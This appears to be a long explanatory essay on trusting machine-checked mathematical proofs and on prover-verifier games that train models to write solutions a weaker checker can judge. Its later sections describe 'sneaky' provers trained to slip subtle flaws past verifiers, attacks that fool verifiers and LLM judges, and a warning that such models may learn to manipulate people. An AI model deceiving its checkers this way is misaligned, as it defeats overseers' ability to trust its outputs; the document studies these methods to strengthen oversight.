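Another bug is directly relevant to the Riemann case. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a bogus proof that appeared to pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's code with version 4.33.1, so a clean compile was weak evidence by itself. The later checks are stronger evidence because they used an exported copy of the proof that contains no code to run, which prevents many of the tricks a malicious file could use.

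Con-leche adds another kind of assurance because it comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) concedes that the compiler used to build con-leche might still have bugs. Lean's developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in Rust, since the same fault is unlikely to exist in both compilers. DeMillo and Lipton are right that some trust always remains, since the official kernel checked con-leche's proof and all of these programs run on hardware that somebody made. But a false Riemann proof would now have to get past several different programs, and no referee's report on a long paper offers comparable assurance that every step follows.

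### Whether the statement means the question

None of these programs can check whether a formal statement expresses what people wanted to know. Buzzard's example is two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The claim is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is different from *c*^*n* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

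A mistake that makes a theorem false is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement should compile. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. For example, if someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem becomes trivially true, and a very short proof will pass every check.

Careful human work can go wrong here as well. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe an example from Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture. He showed that within a ball of radius *r* the density of a packing is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* may depend on the packing. The intended claim used a single constant for all packings. Both versions give the same limit for any one packing as the ball grows, but only the intended one bounds all packings at a fixed radius. Formally, the two claims differ only in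 the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this judgement, an idea they trace to the philosopher James Fetzer. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need the question in formal language, and a person would eventually have to judge whether the formal version meant what people intended.

This seems correct, but programs can still make the decision easier. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI to look for subtle errors in formal statements and to test special cases. Testing zero, for example, would expose the faulty version of Fermat's theorem. Sometimes the existence of a proof is also evidence that the statement is right. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete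 list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence for them is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. An error in the list would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

OpenAI's results of August 2026 show how much people still have to read when a machine checks the proofs. On 1 August the company published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements that people had to judge only 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statement files contained 218 new definitions, often where Mathlib's could have been used. One file, about a problem that underlies some quantum-resistant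 encryption, contained new definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Reviewers had to compare each new definition with the standard meaning.

Good design can reduce how much people have to read. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), about a result on wave-like series, puts everything needed to understand its main theorems in one 170-line file.

| Result | Formal material | What people must judge |
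|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines | One statement already in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Carleson's theorem | More than 17,000 lines | 170 lines |
| OpenAI's ten August results | 20.6 MB of proofs | 55.6 KB of statements, with 218 new definitions |

People can fail to reach a judgment on even a short statement. One of the August results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. Within a day, a critique argued that the groups in the counterexample don't meet a condition the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disputed this, and the argument was still going on four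 weeks later.

The Lean file should have narrowed the dispute. Kallel and El Louadi note that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If the kernel checked the proof correctly, the groups satisfy that condition, and any remaining error must be in another definition. Settling that required a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean, and they found no public sign that such a person had read the 223 lines. OpenAI's records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi admit that this doesn't prove that nobody read the statements. Their evidence also comes from only one company.

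They also suggest why the gap opened. People who checked a proof line by line used to check the statement along the way, since they couldn't follow the argument without understanding its objects. Now that a program checks the lines, someone has to be assigned to check the statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that an author of the original paper audited the formal theorem and every definition it depends on.

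### A Lean file beside a written paper

Many AI results come as a readable paper with Lean code, but the code may not cover the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. DeMillo and Lipton give a lower figure, 162, for the papers that Lean had verified. Three manuscripts have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

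A machine-checked proof may use a different argument from the written proof, even when both prove the same main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

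Their main case is OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a solution can "blow up", or break down in finite time, and released a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The two versions also use different infinite sums to reach their bounds. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure depends on one quantity in the paper and on two in Lean, and neither version follows simply from the other.

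Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and their examples don't weaken the theorem, which the Lean proof establishes by a different argument. OpenAI described the code as formalising the "results presented in" the paper, which needn't mean that it follows every argument. But someone who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives might wrongly assume that the Lean proof guarantees it, so that lemma needs ordinary refereeing.

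They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare one paper with one Lean file. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that matches each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper to the code. As Torres remarks, the Riemann release avoided this problem because it had no written proof to compare with the code.

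### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer work through more cases than people could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and verify it. This proof was not surveyable, so he thought that to accept the theorem, mathematicians had to change their idea of proof to include something like experimental evidence about what a computer had done.

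In the same year Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe theorems through a social process. Colleagues read, criticise and simplify a proof and use it in their own work, and the theorem becomes more trustworthy as it survives. In their 2026 paper DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They write that an unreadable machine proof never goes through the process, so it "fails to function as a proof at all".

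Their predictions are the weakest part of their argument. They expect formal provers always to report failure on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions will always need more repair. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis contradict this. They are more persuasive about the demands on experts' attention. Hundreds of manuscripts now take little effort to produce, but each one still takes an expert a long time to read. They propose that a company pick one important result and send someone to defend it before an audience of mathematicians.

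De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be shareable and must give people understanding. They think proof is special partly because a mathematician can in principle check it without taking anyone's word for it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes the same point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, with Lean as a mechanical sceptic. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them himself.

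Trusting Lean differs from trusting a famous professor because other people can repeat the check, and several groups did so with the Riemann proof within a day or two. But most mathematicians who now accept the theorem are relying on those groups' reports, as they already do with results outside their own fields. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that when an argument spans hundreds of papers, only a few experts in the world may be able to follow the details. The Riemann case goes further because mathematicians accepted the theorem when even Alpöge had not mastered the proof.

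Hales cares most about mathematics being consistent and reliable, which formalisation provides. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Aaronson also expected that mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of code, and thought extracting the ideas would take years.

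Much of this is a disagreement about what a proof is for. A number theorist with a large computer can check the Riemann proof, even if nobody can follow it. De Toffoli and Duede want ideas that people can grasp and reuse, which a verdict of "valid" does not provide. A developer imposing the checkable-only rule has to decide whether it is meant to keep false results out of use or to keep people capable of understanding and directing the field. Machine checking is enough for the first purpose, provided that competent people have judged the statement, but the second also requires explanations.

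Unreadable proofs also don't always stay unreadable. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that an opaque proof may have a shorter and clearer equivalent. Within five days of the Riemann release, Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines.

### Outputs with no formal statement

Software is the closest case to mathematics. Nobody needs to understand the compressed sorting routine described earlier if a program can verify a proof that it sorts every list. This check would also expose a failure on lists of ten items. But someone has to write down what sorting means. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in. A reviewer can understand these two short conditions even without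 understanding the routine. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* argues that carefully reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI writes the proofs.

A proof about a physical design covers a smaller part of the question. A program might verify that, according to a set of equations, a bridge stays within its stress limits under every listed load. Engineers still have to judge whether the equations describe the actual steel and soil, and whether the list includes the loads that will occur. Fetzer likewise argued in 1988 that a proof about a computer program can't show how a physical machine will behave.

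Advice often has no formal statement. A program can check the arithmetic in a ten-year plan for a central bank's bond purchases, and perhaps whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. It can't check that the plan is good for the country, because nobody has a definition of "good for the country" that everyone would accept, and a definition written to make checking possible might leave out what matters most. People therefore have to judge almost everything important about the plan, whereas in the Riemann case they had to judge only one statement and programs could do the rest.

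The division of labour can still help. Kallel and El Louadi propose that every machine-checked claim carry a level of assurance:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The statement is also available separately, so that others can audit it.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has argued in print that the statement matches the original question.

They place the August results at the second level. An adviser could label a plan similarly, marking which calculations a program has verified and naming the people who judged the assumptions. A developer can also test those people by planting misstatements, such as a missing condition or a definition that wrongly admits zero. Kallel and El Louadi warn in particular against reporting that something passed a mechanical check as if that settled a question of meaning. A minister who sees "verified" on the cover of the bond plan should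 be told that the word refers only to the arithmetic.

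## Training a model to write solutions a weaker checker can judge

When an output has no formal statement, a person or another model has to judge it. Developers can try to make judging easier by training the system to write for a weak reader. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) scores them. Part of the time, the prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the verifier then learns from those attempts. Developers hope that solutions a small model can judge reliably will also be easier for people to judge.

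### From interactive proofs to trained networks

The game comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced in the 1980s. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast but limited verifier can question the prover to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This holds however long the problem takes to solve. The exchange helps only if the questions are partly random, according to *iSMC* (2026). If the prover could predict every question, it could send all its answers at once.

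Some claims can be proved in a single message. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers as an example. Suppose a prover claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and sends the integers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. A prover that claimed 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30. A prover that claimed 3 couldn't find two integers to send, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

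A person designed the proof system in that example, but Anil and colleagues wanted neural networks to discover one by playing a game about yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for the right answer, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes". They therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

Whether this works depends on who chooses a strategy first. If the prover commits first, any information in its messages helps the verifier answer "no" when it should, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can choose to always give that question's answer without checking anything. If they commit at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

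Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders. They proved that the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound ways of checking, but only for the case in which the verifier commits first and the question comes afterwards. Game theorists call this kind of equilibrium a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here the verifier, picks its strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can.

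Anil and colleagues tried the game on tiny images. The verifier had to determine whether an image contained a blue plus sign but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no blue plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. It still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a second verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, rejected none.

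### The formal definition and the theorem

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions of maths problems. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* to problem *x* ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. A prover π is checkable by the verifier *v* if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
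- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same model family and every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues ask whether one intelligent system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and type of training, so soundness covers only provers from that family. A more capable prover might still fool the verifier.

Completeness here requires the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee object to this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They require only that the verifier accept every correct solution the prover gives, so a prover that gets some problems wrong can still be checkable. This version fits the checkable-only rule better, because that rule allows a system to be wrong often as long as its wrong outputs fail the check.

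One prover model plays two roles. Write *h*(*x*) for its solution in the "helpful" role and *s*(*x*) for its solution in the "sneaky" role. The players' utilities are:

verifier: −½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] − ½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

prover: ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

E means the average over problems. The penalty *l* is zero only when the verifier's score equals the solution's true correctness. The reward *r* depends on the score and on whether the solution fits the role. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher score must give a higher reward.

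According to Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1, a verifier and a helpful prover are part of an equilibrium of the game where the verifier moves first if and only if the pair is complete and sound. If the pair is complete and sound, no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover already gets the highest possible score. The sneaky prover scores zero with any wrong solution and would score even less with a correct one. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve either.

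Now suppose the players are in equilibrium and the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it sees. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could gain by switching to a correct solution. If some wrong solution would score above zero, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to it. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so the pair must be complete and sound.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the verifier makes no mistakes. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for their game, and justify the assumption by noting that a perfect classifier would make no mistakes. But a perfect classifier could solve every problem itself and wouldn't need a legible solution. The theorem describes the game's outcome with an ideal verifier, but doesn't establish that training can make a weak verifier sound.

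Real models break other assumptions too. The theorem lets the prover be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, whereas a language model picks its words partly at random and can represent only some rules. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found that the earlier guarantee for Anil and colleagues' game depends on restricting the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, some problems have equilibria that are not valid proof systems, as well as valid proof systems that are not equilibria. Kirchner and colleagues therefore aimed for approximate versions of both properties, with a helpful prover that usually passes and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks.

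### A round of training

They used a standard collection of school maths word problems, enlarged with 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, all with known answers. They split the problems in half, so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computing used in its initial training on text). Each round had three steps:

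1. They trained the verifier on correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learned to score the correct ones higher. In the first round the solutions came from the starting model. In later rounds they mixed in solutions from all the earlier provers, always half correct and half wrong.
2. They trained the prover against this fixed verifier by reinforcement learning, assigning it one of the two roles at random. The sneaky role's prompt told it to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and not to point the flaw out.
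3. They stopped when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. They then added the new solutions to the verifier's training mixture and restarted both models from their original weights.

The reward in the second step compares several solutions to one problem. The trainer subtracts the average score from each solution's score to get a centred score. A solution with a centred score of zero or below earns −1. One with a positive centred score earns that score if it suits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Here is how the reward would treat the same four solutions in each role:

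| Solution | Centred score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but in the helpful role it receives no more reward than the wrong ones because the verifier did not find it convincing. This reward applies the checkable-only rule during training. It also breaks a condition of the theorem, because a wrong solution with a centred score of +0.5 would receive −0.5 in the same role, more than the −1 for the correct but unconvincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because putting convincingness first worked better in practice.

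In each round, the prover's solutions became more convincing in both roles. Over successive rounds, the prover needed more and more training steps to become as convincing in the sneaky role as in the helpful one.

### What people could judge afterwards

As the first section described, training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to judge in 45 seconds. The effect was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where reviewers are most needed.

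Kirchner and colleagues ran the same test on the helpful prover. They gave 75 contractors solutions from the starting model, the correctness-only model and the helpful prover after each round. The mix of correct and wrong solutions was balanced, so someone who approved everything would have scored 50%. The contractors worked for at most four hours in total and did not learn whether their verdicts were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

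Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. Checkability training therefore avoided the loss of legibility that came with training for correctness alone.

The solutions became easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than it did when trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the figures at about 60% after checkability training and 80% after correctness-only training, a gap that researchers can also express as extra compute. The gap depends partly on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose a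 stopping point.

Better judgement by reviewers may not make up for so many lost correct answers. Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict on 10% of the legible model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, roughly matching the near-doubling of errors that OpenAI reported. Out of 1,000 problems, they would accept 540 correct and 40 wrong solutions from the legible model, and 640 correct and 40 wrong ones from the other. The legible model makes twice as many mistakes, so the same number get through even though reviewers catch a larger share. With these assumed rates, legibility training isn't worthwhile for school maths. It would have to be justified by its use on harder outputs, where reviewers may do much worse than 80%, or on systems that might try to mislead them.

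The only mistakes in the main human test were honest ones. It included no solutions from the sneaky role, so it can't show whether people can resist deliberate deception, as soundness requires. The only evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They judged most of the sneaky solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. They treat the decline as a sign that solutions which fool a small verifier also fool people. If the decline is real, it is also a warning that the prover was getting better at fooling people even as the verifier became harder to fool.

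The verifier's own soundness did improve. Kirchner and colleagues attacked each verifier with new provers trained only to deceive it, using three different rewards. The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the attacks still worked against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fifth round.

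Over the rounds, the flaws that got past the verifier generally became subtler. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose, but the worst portion's rating stayed very low. This suggests that a typical late solution was mostly sound, with one bad step. But some late solutions still contained glaring mistakes. In one problem, a man burns five logs a day from 1 November to 28 February and gets 75 logs from each tree. The right answer is 8 trees. The verifier gave a high score to a sneaky solution from the fourth round that counted only 14 days, calculated 70 divided by 75 as 16.67, and gave 17 trees as the answer.

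### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes.

| Verifier's pretraining compute, compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, low accuracy and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar to the main experiment |
| The same | High accuracy but poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become more robust |

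With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father kept repeating phrases about defining "useful concepts", then gave the father's age as 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be too weak to check anything, in which case the prover learns whatever meaningless style raises its score. When the two models are the same size, the prover may be able to predict and exploit the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that both explanations are right, but they can't rule out that the training settings did not suit these sizes.

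The workable range probably varies between pairs of models. Kim and Lee used a prover with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They found little improvement in legibility with a verifier of half a billion, about a fourteenth of the prover's size, and switched to one of 1.5 billion. There is also no obvious way to place a human reviewer on this scale, so a developer who uses a small model in place of human reviewers has to test that choice on people, for example by checking whether they catch planted errors.

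### Two weaker rewards

The reward in the worked example puts convincingness first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried one that puts correctness first. Under it, a solution that suits the role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns a fixed penalty of −2. If the four scores in the table were uncentred, the helpful role would earn +2, −2, −1 and −2, so the correct but unconvincing solution would do better than the wrong ones. This reward satisfies the theorem's conditions more closely, but it worked less well. The sneaky role did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds.

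They attribute this to the two roles quickly developing different styles. The helpful role's solutions were mostly correct and the sneaky role's mostly wrong, so a verifier could do well by recognising the style without checking the maths. They tested this by training a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. Under the correctness-first reward, the classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the main reward, it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but little better than guessing in the last. Anyone who trains a verifier on the work of an honest and a dishonest writer should run the same check.

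The other alternative had no roles and rewarded only a high score from the verifier. This is close to ordinary training on human approval, except that the verifier retrains each round on solutions that the prover used to exploit it. The verifiers generally became more robust, but the accuracy of ten contractors who judged the solutions did not change significantly between rounds. The contractor result comes from the same pilot as the human evidence about the verifier as large as its prover, and it is too weak to show that this reward fails to help people.

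### Where the method applies

Kirchner and colleagues tested their method on one collection of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions. The method also works only where someone can put the reasons for an answer into words. It fails for recognising a face, to use their example, because people do this easily but can't explain it in a way a stranger could check.

The need for known answers is the most serious restriction, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on knowing which solutions are right. Nobody has a set of known answers for long-range policy advice. Developers would have to train the model on problems with known answers and hope that it kept writing checkable solutions for problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues think that training on varied subjects might make this happen, but they did not test it.

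Without known answers, a model can only be trained on the verifier's judgment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned with enough training to produce patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced better models than training with judges that didn't, but it also produced models that were highly effective at fooling other judges. A verifier can therefore be unsound even when it is much stronger than the prover.

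Success is also harder to measure in these areas. Researchers often ask people or a strong model whether reasoning is easy to follow. However, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can look coherent at every step and still skip something only a strong model can fill in. A strong judge may therefore miss a gap that would prevent a weaker one from following the reasoning.

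Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that their set-up exaggerated the loss of accuracy. The prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, so pressure to be readable may have interfered with its reasoning. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write the explanation, which Kim and Lee later did.

### More questions and stronger guarantees

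In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They also replaced average error with worst-case error, so a verifier does badly if the prover can fool it on even one input. They proved that, with these changes, the equilibria in which the verifier moves first correspond exactly to valid interactive proofs. Such an equilibrium is hard to reach because a developer has only a limited set of examples and can't observe the worst case directly.

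In another version, the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate with each other, much as police interview suspects in separate rooms.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested these games on computer code. They had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into some correct programs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as the prover, and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. The best versions of the game were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained to work alone. But part of this advantage arose because the lone verifier had not been trained as well as it could have been. When they improved the training method, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the interactive versions changed little. The new method did reduce the share of programs that each version misjudged in all ten attempts.

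Hammond and Adam-Day caution against treating such methods as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that because the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, the powerful model might learn to manipulate people too.

Amit and colleagues train only the prover, which they call a self-proving model. A person writes the verifier as an ordinary program, such as one that checks greatest common divisors, and proves that it is sound. The proof guarantees soundness for every answer and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

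This approach separates two figures that are easy to confuse. A model's correctness is the share of its answers that are right, and its verifiability is the share that it both gets right and proves to the verifier. Amit and colleagues trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
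| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Under the checkable-only rule, only the last column counts. The model in the second row gets almost every answer right, but a user would have to discard nearly two fifths of them. Showing the model the steps Euclid's algorithm takes to reach a proof reduced the loss to 3.8 percentage points, measured from the 99.8% of answers that are correct without the rule. Reinforcement learning helped and needed no more example proofs, but it was slow, and it works only if the starting model already produces some proofs that pass.

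The method requires a hand-written verifier and, so far, a separate model for each type of question. Lean's kernel is a much more general verifier, and Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving.

Balcan and colleagues describe a compromise in which a developer learns a checker from examples but can still guarantee that it never accepts faulty reasoning. The developer starts with a finite list of candidate checkers, one of which must be right, and discards any that disagree with the labelled examples. The combined checker accepts a piece of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates do. The guarantee holds because the right candidate is never discarded. The method sacrifices completeness, since a single mistaken candidate can block a good solution. The number of examples needed to make this rare grows in proportion to the length of the list, so the method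 would be impractical for anything like a language model.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) also treats the two kinds of error separately. It gives a condition under which a weak model, paired with a checker that learned from the model's outputs, can be much more accurate than the model alone.

### Tests with newer models

In 2026, Kim and Lee ran a smaller version of Kirchner and colleagues' training as a comparison for their own method. The prover was Llama-2-7b and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, models from 2023 and 2024. The prover solved 22.3% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for a model they trained only to be correct. This supports the finding that training for legibility lowers accuracy, but the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The prover did not reason privately before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee think may have been another main cause of the loss. They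 did not test whether people found the solutions easier to judge.

Two 2026 papers tested newer models using the exchange between prover and verifier, but without the training. In Zhang and colleagues' deception test, the prover was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the checker was Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 6.1% of wrong answers. The prover was told to deceive the checker but had not been trained against it. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover needed thousands of training steps to find its best attacks, so a trained prover might get far more than 6.1% of its wrong answers accepted.

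In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the prover breaks its answer into smaller claims and the verifier challenges them. The system treats the answer as reliable only if the claims survive without revision. With GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, surviving answers were right much more often than other answers in chemistry, but only 9.9 percentage points more often in physics. The verifier could catch breaks in the logic without subject knowledge. It was less able to catch a prover that started from a confident but mistaken premise, because finding the right question required knowledge of physics. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, surviving a challenge was almost worthless as a sign that an answer was right, because the verifier lacked the necessary knowledge or accepted answers too easily.

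## Solving first and writing the explanation afterwards

In the original prover-verifier game, a language model has to find the answer and justify it in the same text. This may reduce its accuracy, because it does much of its reasoning by writing. False starts, repeated calculations and second methods may help it reach the right answer, but they also make the text harder to check. People avoid this conflict by working on scrap paper and then writing a clean copy.

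Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model write the clean copy, partly for accuracy and partly because rewarding a model for good-looking reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions. The risk should be smaller if training rewards only the clean copy for looking good.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver on school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and then left it unchanged. The rest of the game has three roles:

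- **The answer-preserving translator** sees the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working in a clear form. It must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong.
- **The sneaky translator** also sees the true answer, and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem to know what to avoid.
- **The verifier** scores solutions from both translators and learns to tell correct ones from wrong ones.

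The same model is used for both translators, with different instructions for each. Kim and Lee call the first translator "faithful", meaning only that its answer matches the solver's.

The translator has to keep the solver's answers even when they are wrong, so Kim and Lee need a looser definition of completeness. The verifier must accept every correct solution, but the solver need not always be right. Their soundness condition is stricter than Kirchner and colleagues' because the verifier must score every possible wrong solution zero, not just those a similar model might write. They prove that when the verifier moves first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps every answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

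When the solver is wrong, the answer-preserving translator in this theorem gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer convincing. That is also the sneaky translator's task, so only the verifier's soundness protects the reader.

In training, Kim and Lee used another reward that partly corrects this. They compared four translations of the same working and standardised the verifier's scores so that the average was zero. The answer-preserving translator's rewards might look like this:

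| Translation | If the solver was right | If the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, scores +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Keeps the answer, scores +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Keeps the answer, scores below average | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

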